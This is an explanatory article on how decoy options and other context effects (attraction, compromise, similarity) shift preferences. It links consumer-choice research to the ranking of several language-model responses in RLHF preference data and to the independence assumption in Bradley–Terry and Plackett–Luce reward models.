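# Attraction, Compromise and Similarity Effects When Several Model Responses Are Ranked

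## Choice sets, rankings and the independence assumption

The attraction, compromise and similarity effects are three ways in which a preference between two options can depend on which other options are present. Consumer researchers described them in choices among products. They could also affect evaluations of large language models, because developers often ask people or other language models to compare several answers to one prompt at once. If a third answer can change which of the first two is preferred, the results depend on which answers were shown together as well as on the answers themselves. The statistical models that developers usually fit to these results cannot represent this dependence, because they give each answer one fixed strength regardless of the other answers shown. Most of the evidence on the three effects comes from products and other options with a few listed attributes,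 and far less comes from complete model responses.

### How a ranking becomes training data

Most preference data are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare responses to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to score responses consistently with those comparisons, and the developer then tunes the language model toward responses that score highly. Annotators usually compare two responses at a time. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes that this pairwise format has become so common that people often use "RLHF" to mean learning from pairwise preferences. But an annotator who has already read the prompt can judge more than two responses, and some projects ask them to.

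The best-known historical case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, labelers ranked between K = 4 and K = 9 responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses implies an order for every pair among them, which makes K(K−1)/2 pairs: 6 for a ranking of four, 36 for a ranking of nine. The reward model then trained on the pairs. For each one the loss was

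−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The 36 pairs from one ranking are far from being 36 independent observations. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. That cured the overfitting. It did not put the set back into the loss, which for any pair contains two scores and no trace of the other responses the labeler was looking at.

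In the other format, annotators choose only the best response. A current example is Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released from Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries each chose one preferred response out of four, for a total of 233,319 comparisons. In *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, annotators saw five responses in random order and rated each for relevance and fluency before selecting an overall favourite. A favourite carries less information than a ranking because it doesn't show how the other responses compare with each other. A choice among K responses yields only K−1 pairs, each matching the winner with one of the others. When Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, expanded 10,964 of the four-way choices in Community Alignment,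 they got 32,891 pairs, or three per choice, where full rankings would have given six.

LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score, compare or rank responses, now do some of this comparing. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, several judges score two responses at a time for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. They score each pair twice, with the positions swapped, because judges tend to favour responses in a certain position. A judge can also order three or more responses at once, which is called listwise ranking.

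### The choice set and the attribute space

The choice set is the group of options a chooser sees together in one judgement. Choice researchers describe how an added option relates to the existing ones by placing them all in an attribute space, with one axis for each relevant attribute. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) gives price against quality and power against reliability as typical pairs of axes. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form a frontier, and moving along it to improve on one attribute means doing worse on another.

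Model responses fit this description reasonably well. In HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, each response has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows an entry in which an answer about why the sky is blue gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity.

The following sections use an example with two axes, completeness and readability. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to appeal a parking fine. Response A covers every deadline, exception and form in long, dense paragraphs. Response B is a few plain sentences that anyone can follow, but it leaves out the exceptions. On invented ten-point scales, A is at (8, 3) and B is at (3, 8). Neither dominates the other, so a reader's preference depends on how much they care about each quality.

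A product's price is printed on its label, but readers have to infer how complete a response is, and two readers may place the same response at different points on that scale. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the positions of options as unknown for much the same reason, because the attributes that drive a choice are often missing from their descriptions. An experimenter who writes a response meant to be "slightly less complete than A" therefore has to check that readers see it that way.

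### Models with one strength per response

Annotators disagree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength s and sets

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If the strength is the exponential of a reward, s = exp(r), this becomes σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is exactly the quantity inside InstructGPT's loss. The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to larger sets. The probability of choosing response i from a set S is its share of the total strength:

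P(i | S) = s(i) / (sum of s(j) over all j in S).

A full ranking comes from repeating that choice, with the chooser picking the best response in the set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls models in this family pervasive in post-training, the stage at which developers shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text.

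If response A has strength 2 and responses B and C each have strength 1, the model predicts that A wins with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 when only those two are compared. When C is added, the total strength is 4, so A wins with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. Adding C reduces the probabilities for A and B by the same proportion, a quarter, so the ratio between them stays 2 to 1. That ratio would be the same whatever C's strength, and whether C read like A, B or neither.

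The same holds for rankings. The orders A-B-C and A-C-B each have probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. The orders B-A-C and C-A-B have probability 1/6 each, and the two orders that put A last have probability 1/12 each. A ranks above B in A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B, so the probability that A ranks above B is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3, the same as when only A and B are compared.

This justifies splitting a ranking into pairs, provided the model is true. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that if rankings follow Plackett–Luce with a linear reward, fitting whole rankings and fitting the split pairs both converge on the correct reward. Fitting whole rankings needs less data for the same precision. The proof does not cover rankings that depart from the model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which studies rankings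 of simulated robot behaviour rather than text, points out that splitting discards the joint structure of a ranking. That structure includes any effect the set has on how two of its members are ranked against each other.

### Independence and regularity

The fixed ratio has a name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It holds if, for any two options A and B and any two choice sets S and T that contain both,

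P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | T) / P(B | T).

Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option to a set never raises the probability of choosing any option already in it. The invented numbers below show three ways of adding a third response, C, to a pair in which A and B each win half the time.

| Choice set | A | B | C | A-to-B ratio | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
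| A and B only | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| C draws equally on both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.0 | holds | holds |
| C draws mostly on B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.5 | fails | holds |
| A gains outright | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.2 | fails | fails |

Anything that breaks regularity also breaks IIA. If the ratio between A and B stays fixed while C takes a fifth of the choices, A and B both shrink to four fifths of their old shares, so regularity holds. If A instead rises from 0.50 to 0.55, at most 0.45 is left for B, so the ratio rises from 1 to at least 1.22. The converse is false. In the third row of numbers, the ratio changes by half, but A and B both lose share, so regularity still holds.

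A group's choices can also violate IIA without anyone's preferences changing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a crowd in which half the people like dogs and half like cats. Asked to choose between the words "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. When "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog" but the cat lovers divide between "cat" and "feline", so the shares are 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for each of the others. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" has doubled. Differences in taste alone cannot violate regularity, however. Someone with a fixed order of preference who picks A from A, B and C would also pick A from A and B, so adding C cannot raise A's share in any mixture of such people. A reliable rise means that the set itself changed how at least some people judged the options.

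Xu and colleagues also measured how much the independence assumption can reduce a reward model's accuracy. They used one prompt, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. It was asked to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it chose a fuller answer about 70% of the time in every set they tried. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. Another, trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, was accurate less than 50% of the time because it had learned to score the less popular answer higher.

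The three fuller answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the short answer gets 30%, so a model with one strength per response has to rate the short answer higher. Splitting the choices into pairs would not have helped. In every ten sets, the seven wins for a fuller answer give seven pairs in which it beats the short one, but the three wins for the short answer give nine pairs, because it beats three rivals each time. Full rankings would have given the right order, by 21 pairs to 9, if each simulated annotator had put all the answers of the preferred kind first. This was a single prompt with a language model standing in for people, so it is weak evidence of how large the damage is in ordinary datasets. It does show that the damage can reverse the order and that it depends on whether annotators rank all the answers or only pick one.

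### Arrow's condition of the same name

Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, has a different condition with the same name, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which comes from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. Arrow's condition takes each person's complete ordering as given and restricts the rule that combines these orderings, so that whether the group ranks A above B may depend only on how each person ranks A against B.

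*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Arrow's independence condition with five people choosing a favourite colour. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins. When green is added, the three rank blue, red, green, and the two rank red, green, blue. Nobody has changed their order of red and blue. But if a developer pools all the pairwise comparisons and counts wins, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. According to an earlier proof that the paper builds on, standard RLHF behaves like this count and so fails Arrow's condition.

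Either condition can fail while the other holds. Each of the five people is consistent, and the violation comes from how their votes are counted. A single LLM judge that prefers A to B in one set and B to A in another may violate the IIA of choice probabilities, although no votes are counted. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition on choice probabilities, because its fitted strengths keep their ratios in every choice set. Its use in RLHF still fails the other condition, because the fitted strengths depend on which alternatives were in the data. From here on, IIA means the condition on choice probabilities, whether they belong to one judge or to a group of annotators whose choices are pooled.

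### Predictions for the running example

In each effect, adding a particular kind of third response changes the ratio of A's share to B's. In the attraction effect, a response that is as hard to read as A and slightly less complete, such as one at (7, 3), raises A's share relative to B's. In the compromise effect, a response at (10, 1), which is more complete than A but harder to read, makes A the middle option and also raises its share relative to B's. In the similarity effect, a near copy of A draws disproportionately from A, which lowers A's share relative to B's.

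## The attraction effect in consumer choice

In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option makes people choose that option more often. The standard demonstration is in Huber, Payne and Puto's *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). One of its questions offered beers described only by price and average quality score from a blind tasting. The target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and scored 50 out of 100, while the competitor cost $2.60 and scored 70, so a buyer could reasonably prefer either. The decoy cost $1.80 and scored 40. It is called "asymmetrically dominated" because it is dominated by the target, which offers better beer at the same price, but not by the competitor, which costs more.

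### The 1982 experiment

The 153 participants, all business students, answered questions that each showed three options with two attributes. Besides beer, they chose among cars (ride quality and fuel economy), restaurants (driving time and food quality), lotteries (chance of winning and size of the prize), instant film (developing time and colour fidelity) and television sets (picture distortion and reliability). Four groups saw different decoys, so in every category the same product was the target for some students and the competitor for others. Two weeks later, 102 of the students answered the same questions with the decoys removed (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1981, an earlier version of *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*).

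Each category had four combinations of target and decoy. In 18 of the 24 combinations, the target's share was higher with the decoy than without it, and the average gain across all 24 was 9.2 percentage points. The average gain was largest for television sets (16 points) and smallest for lotteries (2 points). Results for individual combinations varied more widely, partly because each was tested on 40 students or fewer. For example, one television's share rose from 25% to 62%.

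The effect was weaker when Huber and colleagues compared each student's two sets of answers. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. In 109 of 552 cases, a student switched between the target and the competitor. In 69 of these, the student chose the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent, while the other 40 showed the reverse. This difference was statistically significant, but the result was only marginal (p < 0.10) in a stricter test that also counted the 8 cases in which a student switched from the target to the decoy. Huber and colleagues thought the effect was probably smaller because some students simply repeated their answers from two weeks before.

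The larger estimate doesn't compare entirely separate groups either, because the figures without a decoy come from some of the same students on their second attempt. But a general shift toward one product over the two weeks would cancel out in the average, since each product served as both target and competitor.

Researchers have since reported the effect in many other settings, including risky choices and the choices of young children, honeybees and even slime moulds, but a growing number of studies have found no effect or a reversed one (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025, *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*).

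### The first clear violation of regularity

By 1982 researchers already knew that the independence of irrelevant alternatives could fail, because a new option tends to take more from options that resemble it. But regularity had held up, and in 1977 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose choice model underlies Plackett–Luce, wrote that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. The known exceptions were thought experiments. In one, a diner refuses to order the most expensive dish on a menu, so adding a still more expensive dish makes the previous one acceptable. This exception depends on the diner having a rule about the menu as a whole, whereas the students choosing beer from a price and a score violated regularity without such a rule.

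Earlier experiments may have missed violations because the options they added were good enough for people to choose. If a new option takes a fifth of all choices and also pushes some people toward the target, the target can still lose share overall, which hides the push. A dominated decoy takes almost no choices. In the 1982 experiment it got only 2%, so the push raised the target's overall share.

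When nobody chooses the decoy, any change in the other two options' shares violates regularity, because one share must have risen. Random variation would also produce such changes. The result is informative because Huber and colleagues predicted which option's share would rise, and it rose on average in all six categories. Differences in taste alone can't explain this rise.

The claim to be first needs a small qualification, because Koscielniak and Tyszka (2019) report in *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie* that Tadeusz Tyszka was already studying the phenomenon in 1977, although his work appeared only in 1983.

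Dominated options also cause trouble for models with one strength per option even when people choose between only two options at a time. Suppose everyone prefers the target beer to the decoy. The Bradley–Terry model then has to give the decoy a strength of practically zero relative to the target. If buyers split about evenly between target and competitor, those two have similar strengths, so the competitor should also beat the decoy nearly every time. But some buyers would choose the decoy, which costs $1.80 and scores 40, over the competitor, which costs $2.60 and scores 70, so no set of strengths fits all three pairs. Luce had dealt with this by restricting his model to options that don't dominate one another, and many later tests of choice models left dominated options out.

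### Ariely's subscription example

The best-known illustration of the effect comes from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*, a popular book on behavioural economics. *The Economist* had advertised an internet subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and a combined print and internet subscription, also for $125. Ariely gave these options to 100 students at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Sixteen chose internet only, none chose print only, and 84 chose the combination. When he removed the print-only option and asked again, 68% chose internet only and 32% chose the combination, according to A Learning Day's *On Decoys and High Price Entrees* (2012).

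| Option | With print-only | Without print-only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only, $59 | 16% | 68% |
| Print only, $125 | 0% | – |
| Print and internet, $125 | 84% | 32% |

Including an option that no one chose raised the combination's share from 32% to 84%. With samples of about a hundred, chance could not plausibly produce a difference that large, and the increase violates regularity. So the example shows that removing an unchosen option can change what most people in a group choose.

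Ariely's subscription example shows much less about why the decoy works. Readers can infer from the print-only price that the publisher thinks print alone is worth $125, which makes the internet access look free. Someone who had no idea what a print subscription should cost has learned something useful and may sensibly change their mind. Students could infer less from the prices in the beer question, because it stated the quality of each beer. Ariely's comparison also uses a decoy for only one option. The 1982 experiment put decoys beside each product in turn and found that shares moved toward whichever one was the target, but the subscription example has no version in which a poor internet-only offer helps the $59 option. It also covers a single product and students who weren't spending money, so its 52-point shift doesn't indicate the usual size of the effect. The average shift in the 1982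 experiment was less than a fifth of that.

### Where the decoy goes

Huber and colleagues compared four kinds of decoy, each worse than the target in a different way. A range decoy matches the target on the target's strong attribute but is worse on its weak one, which widens the range of values on the weak attribute. An extreme range decoy is even worse on the weak attribute. A frequency decoy is worse on the target's strong attribute, where it adds another value between those of the target and the competitor. A range-frequency decoy is worse on both. The beer decoys below are for a target at $1.80 and 50 points. The response decoys follow the same patterns in the parking-fine example, where response A is at (8, 3) for completeness and readability and response B is at (3, 8). The gains are averages across the product categories in the 1982 experiment.

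| Position | Beer decoy | Response decoy for A | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $1.80, quality 40 | (8, 2) | 13 points |
| Extreme range | $1.80, quality 30 | (8, 1) | 13 points |
| Range-frequency | $2.20, quality 40 | (7, 2) | 8 points |
| Frequency | $2.20, quality 50 | (7, 3) | 4 points |

The 4-point gain from frequency decoys was not statistically significant, and both kinds of range decoy produced significantly larger gains. A decoy's position could even determine whether an option's share rose or fell. The $1.80 beer was chosen by 43% of students without a decoy, 63% with the range decoy and 35% with the range-frequency decoy, though fewer than 40 students saw each version.

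A phantom decoy is an option that people see but can't have, such as a sold-out product still in the catalogue. Unlike an ordinary decoy, it is usually better than the target. A phantom for response A might be at (8, 4), as complete as A and slightly easier to read, but no longer available. Nobody can choose a phantom, so any change in the other options' shares must come from people having seen it.

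### Why a decoy helps the target

A decoy may change how large the differences between the other options look. The target beer scores 20 points lower on quality than the competitor, which is the whole range when only those two are on offer. A decoy that scores 40 widens the range to 30 points, so the 20-point gap covers two thirds of it. With a decoy that scores 30, the gap covers only half. Huber and colleagues took the idea from research on perception, where people rate stimuli as closer together when the set has a wider range. A frequency decoy would instead affect how people see the price difference. A beer at $2.20 adds a step between $1.80 and $2.60, which may make the 80-cent gap feel wider.

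This explanation doesn't require anyone to notice that the target dominates the decoy, so a decoy should still work if it is only nearly dominated. In one hypothetical example, a shop can't sell a $150 camel-hair jacket beside a $100 one until it displays another at $250. The explanation also predicts that an extreme range decoy should work better than a moderate one, but both produced the same 13-point effect.

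Another explanation is that dominance gives people a reason to choose the target. Choosing between the target and the competitor means weighing price against quality, and there is no obvious way to do that. But the target is clearly better than the decoy, which gives people who want an easy or defensible choice a reason to pick it. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, proposed that people actively look for dominance to simplify the task.

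If they are right, how far the decoy falls below the target should matter little once the dominance is obvious, which fits the equal gains from moderate and extreme range decoys. Range-frequency decoys should do worse because people have to check both attributes to see the dominance, and these decoys did do worse. The weak result for frequency decoys is harder to explain this way, since a beer of the same quality at a higher price is just as obviously a bad deal. The two explanations also make different predictions about complicated choices. With more options or attributes, dominance becomes harder to spot, so the effect should shrink if it depends on having a reason. If it depends on how people perceive the range, it could persist or even grow, because people can take in the range with a quick scan.

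People may also treat the options as evidence about what other people buy. Two cheap beers and one expensive one might suggest that cheap beer is popular. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, tested this with beer, cars and television sets and found support for it. Seven variables together explained much of the effect, including how popular the decoy seemed, how similar it seemed to the target, and how much people knew about the product. An effect that comes from such inferences should disappear when people know that the selection does not reflect demand, for instance because a computer generated the options at random.

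The remaining explanation concerns the order and number of comparisons. Eye-tracking studies that Rath and colleagues cite suggest that people often look at options two at a time. In the simplest version, each option gets a point for every comparison it wins. The target beats the decoy and ties with the competitor, so it gets one point. If the competitor ties with the decoy or loses to it, the target finishes one point ahead of the competitor. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the target and competitor have one point each and the decoy has no effect. A decoy should therefore help the target only if the competitor does not reliably beat the decoy. This explanation also predicts that the effect will depend on which pairs people compare. A phantom that beats the target should not help it, because the target loses that comparison.

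*A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, reports a direct test of the attraction effect. Participants saw three blurred options and could uncover only two at a time. In the first experiment, 40 people chose among hypothetical consumer goods and could compare any pair. When only choices of the target or the competitor are counted, the target's share averaged 54.6%, where 50% would mean no effect.

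The second experiment blocked one of the three comparisons on each trial. The options were now pairs of bars, and participants had to pick the pair with the greatest total length. Before each final choice, the program showed the options one by one until all three had been visible for the same total time. The target's share was 58% when participants couldn't compare the competitor with the decoy, and 43% when they couldn't compare the target with the decoy. The range of values alone can't easily explain that gap, because participants saw the same three options for equal times in both conditions. The researchers had predicted a difference between the conditions, but they treated the drop below 50% as exploratory. They analysed data from only 18 participants, and judging the length of bars is quite different from choosing a product.

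### A decoy for the parking-fine answers

An experimenter could help response A by copying its dense paragraphs and deleting the one that explains late appeals. This copy, response C, is as hard to read as A and less complete, which puts it at (7, 3). A dominates C, but B does not, because C covers exceptions that B leaves out. C is a frequency decoy, the kind that had the smallest effect in 1982. A range decoy would keep everything in A but run the paragraphs together into one block of text, which would put it at about (8, 2).

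To calculate example shares under the pairwise explanation, suppose that readers split evenly between A and B, always prefer A to C, and prefer C to B with probability q. Each reader compares two responses picked at random, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the remaining response.

- If the first pair is A and C, A wins and then beats B half the time, so A's chance is 1/2.
- If the first pair is A and B, A wins half the time and then beats C, so its chance is again 1/2.
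- If the first pair is B and C, C knocks out B with probability q and then loses to A. Otherwise A meets B. A's chance is q + (1 − q)/2.

Averaging the three gives probabilities of 1/2 + q/6 for A, 1/2 − q/3 for B and q/6 for C. With q = 0.3, the shares are as follows.

| Choice set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| A, B and C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.55, which violates regularity. Under Plackett–Luce, C's 5% would come from A and B in proportion to their shares, leaving each with 0.475. A's gain depends entirely on readers who prefer C to B. If q is 0, meaning that everyone finds the short, plain answer better than the incomplete long one, adding the decoy leaves A at 0.50, even though C is still asymmetrically dominated on the intended scores.

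## Where the attraction effect fails or reverses in people

Participants in the 1982 experiment saw each beer or television as a pair of numbers. Most later demonstrations used the same format, and two teams have reported that the effect mostly disappears without it. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies with drinks, hotel rooms, films, gambles and other options. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 73 choice sets from 23 classes of product. Only 11 attempts produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power.

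### Taking the numbers away

Across 37 of the 38 studies by Frederick and colleagues, whether the attraction effect appeared depended heavily on how the options were presented. Half of the studies used options that people could taste, see or recognise. In one, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also got a grape drink mixed at half strength. The rest included attempts to replicate earlier findings and experiments that showed the same options with and without numbers.

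| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for every attribute | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers for every attribute, plus a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute tasted, touched, pictured or described without numbers | 27 | 0 |

The most informative tests changed only how the chances were shown. In one, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516 (the target). The decoy, a 23% chance of winning $507, was worse than the target in both respects. When people read the chances as percentages, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28%. When they saw each chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. In a second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, the target's share rose from 21% to 37% with percentages and from 34% to 35% with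 wheels.

In both experiments, the two formats gave almost the same share once the decoy was present. Without a decoy, people who read percentages took the risky gamble less often than those who saw the wheels. So the wheels may have changed how people weighed risk against prize money, as well as how they responded to the decoy.

Television sets gave a similar result. With numerical ratings of picture quality, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. With sample images instead of ratings, the share fell from 53% to 35%, though the fall was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Frederick and colleagues repeated the test with 4,033 web users and replicated the numerical effect but not the fall. The second numerical result calls for some caution because 16% of the web users who saw numbers picked the decoy, and the effect appeared only after the team subtracted an estimate of random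 answers.

Frederick and colleagues also used a demanding standard. They counted an attraction effect only if the target's share of all choices rose, which violates regularity. A target can gain on its competitor without meeting that standard. In the hotel study, a $180 room's share fell from 70% to 67% when a slightly shabbier $180 room was added. But 13% of people chose the shabbier room, so among those who chose one of the original two, the target's share rose from 70% to 77%. Recalculating the shares this way doesn't restore the effect across all 19 studies of realistic options, since the target lost ground in 12 and gained or held level in 7.

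### Options described in words

Verbal descriptions are the closest of these formats to model responses, and they produced no stronger an attraction effect than pictures did. Sankar Sen reported in 1998 that a decoy raised a target restaurant's share from 38% to 61% when people read short descriptions of the food and atmosphere. His analysis left out everyone who chose the decoy, which makes the two groups hard to compare. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the test with 199 people, the target's share was 47% without the decoy and 49% with it.

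They also tested frozen orange juice in three formats. When the juices were described by a price and a quality score, a decoy raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. When a sentence about the taste was added to the score, the share rose from 14% to 26%. In a follow-up with 517 people, they kept the sentences but dropped the scores, and the effect disappeared. Some participants also converted the sentences into scores out of 100, and only 10% of them scored all three juices within 10 points of the intended values, so most people did not see the options as the experimenters intended. Yang and Lynn likewise found that meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures made the effect substantially smaller.

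The subscription example from *Predictably Irrational* also failed to replicate. Of 256 picnickers in Boston, 26% chose the combined subscription without the print-only option and 23% with it. Among 2,003 web users, the figures were 25% and 21%. Unlike Ariely's students, some people chose the print-only option when they saw it (9% of the picnickers and 18% of the web users). They had either missed the free internet access or didn't want it, so the print-only subscription was a weak decoy for them.

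### What the 1982 team replied

Huber, Payne and Puto answered in the same year with *Let's be honest about the attraction effect*. As Rath and colleagues summarise the reply, a test can fail for four reasons:

- People already have a strong preference between the two original options.
- They have trouble seeing that the target dominates the decoy.
- They differ in how much weight they give to each attribute.
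- They strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson (2014) found it unsurprising that the attraction effect disappears when something else matters more to the choice or when people don't notice that one option dominates another. He argued that the effect often appears in properly designed studies, particularly when price is one of the attributes.

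The point about strong preferences is a good answer to many of the taste studies. An even split between cherry and grape could mean that most people are undecided, or that half love cherry and half love grape. A decoy can only sway the undecided, and the group's shares can't be used to tell how many there are. Differences in how people weigh the attributes cause the same problem.

Dislike of the decoy may explain the one significant reversal among the 27 tests without full numbers. The share choosing Volvic Spring Water fell from 70% to 52% when people also saw a bottle called Duck Fart Spring Water. Other decoys, including a mouldy orange and an earwax-flavoured jelly bean, are certainly worse than the targets, but they may also put people off anything similar.

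The reply is much less convincing about the gambles. People who read percentages strongly preferred the safe gamble, and the decoy still worked. People could also read the wheels, since their average estimates of the chances were 71% and 28%, and the true values were 73% and 28%. Across the two experiments, only one of the 324 people who saw wheels with a decoy chose the decoy. Those who took the safe gamble may never have compared the two risky ones, so some may not have noticed that one dominated the other. But nothing on the list clearly explains why percentages produced an effect and wheels did not.

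The reply also narrows the original claim. If the effect occurs only when people are torn between two options and can easily see that one of them beats a third, it may be real but rare in ordinary choices.

### Pictures of amounts and pictures of kinds

Later experiments showed that the attraction effect doesn't require numbers. By 2021, when Trendl and colleagues added to the doubts about the effect, researchers had very rarely found it with real objects or photographs of them. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, suspected that the effect depends on what the picture shows. They distinguished quantitative attributes, such as a bottle's volume, where people can see that one option has twice as much as another, from qualitative attributes, such as color, where they can't make that comparison.

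In their first experiment, about 1,500 people chose between a big, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. The decoy was the same size and price as one of the two bottles, but only partly full. A partly filled big bottle raised the full big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and a partly filled small bottle raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. The effect remained when the researchers added price tags and when they placed the competitor between the target and the decoy. They also found it with seats at different distances from two speakers, with games of chance drawn as pool tables, and with photographs that varied in size and resolution.

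With qualitative attributes, the effect reversed.

| Options | Flaw in the decoy | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf fabrics | Less attractive version of the target | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Company logos | Uneven letter spacing | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Arrow signs | Distorted arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% |

The scarf result is the weakest of the three. Brendl and colleagues dropped 677 of the 1,496 participants because they preferred the decoy to the target or couldn't decide between them, and some of the rest may still have seen the decoy as a reasonable choice. That problem hardly arises with the logos and signs, where at most 1.5% of the people who saw a decoy chose it.

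*The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* also supports the idea that pictures of amounts can produce the effect. According to Aviz (2016), two experiments that plotted options as points on a scatterplot found good evidence for the effect, and a third was inconclusive.

But the distinction between amounts and kinds doesn't explain all the failures. The shaded part of a wheel is an amount, yet the wheels produced no effect. Television pictures that varied in sharpness also failed to produce it, although photographs that varied in resolution did in Basel. Brendl and colleagues don't claim that a visible amount is either necessary or sufficient for the effect. They also used different products for the two kinds of attribute, so something else about the logos and signs could have caused the reversal. The two original logos, for instance, differed only in typeface, so there was no trade-off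 between attributes for a decoy to influence.

### The repulsion effect

A drop in the target's share relative to the competitor's, like the one with the logos, is called a repulsion effect. The usual explanation is that a bad option makes similar options look worse. Frederick and colleagues cite a thought experiment by the economist David Kreps, in which thinking about mediocre French food makes excellent French food less appealing. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people treat the target and decoy as examples of one category and judge both by what is typical of it. In all the explanations of attraction, by contrast, the decoy makes the target look better.

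Repulsion also occurs when people judge size rather than express preferences. Trueblood and colleagues (2013) asked 49 students to pick the largest of three rectangles. Two had the same area but different orientations, and the third (the decoy) was a slightly smaller version of one of them (the target). Making the decoy narrower raised the target's share by about 2 percentage points, while making it shorter had no effect. When Frederick and colleagues ran a similar test with 179 people, the target's share fell from 47% to 42%. Most of that drop went to the decoy, which took 8% of the choices, but the target also declined slightly relative to the competitor.

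The layout of the options also matters. Spektor and colleagues (2018) found reversals when the stimuli were not in a line, and Evans and colleagues (2021) found a reversal in size judgements when the competitor was between the target and its decoy. The attraction effect persisted in the olive oil experiments under a similar arrangement, so results from size judgements may not carry over to preferences.

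Rath and colleagues have since argued that perceptual experiments failed because their decoys weren't truly asymmetrically dominated. For example, suppose participants must find the rectangle with the largest area. The target is 10 wide and 6 high, the competitor is 6 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 9 wide and 6 high. Only the target dominates the decoy in width and height, because the decoy is wider than the competitor. But the target and competitor both have an area of 60 and the decoy has an area of 54, so the decoy loses to both. If people compare areas accurately, the competitor beats the decoy as easily as the target does, and the pairwise explanation of attraction predicts no effect.

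This argument explains a missing effect better than a reversed one. It also doesn't apply to the half-strength Kool-Aid or the uneven logo, where people were choosing what they liked.

### Wine and flights

The studies above were all experiments. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, instead analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British supermarket chain. They took prices from the sales records and quality from average ratings on Vivino, a wine review website. The records didn't list what was on the shelves, so the researchers assumed that all the wines sold in one store on one day had been available together. This gave 24,803 choice sets of 5 to 20 wines.

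They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines, each with a cheaper bottle and a better-rated one that sold about equally well. In some stores, the cheaper wine of a pair dominated the average of the other wines on sale, meaning it had a lower price and a higher rating, while in other stores the better-rated wine did. Customers shifted by roughly 1 percentage point toward whichever wine dominated the average. The shift nearly disappeared among people who bought wine often, perhaps because they already knew what they liked.

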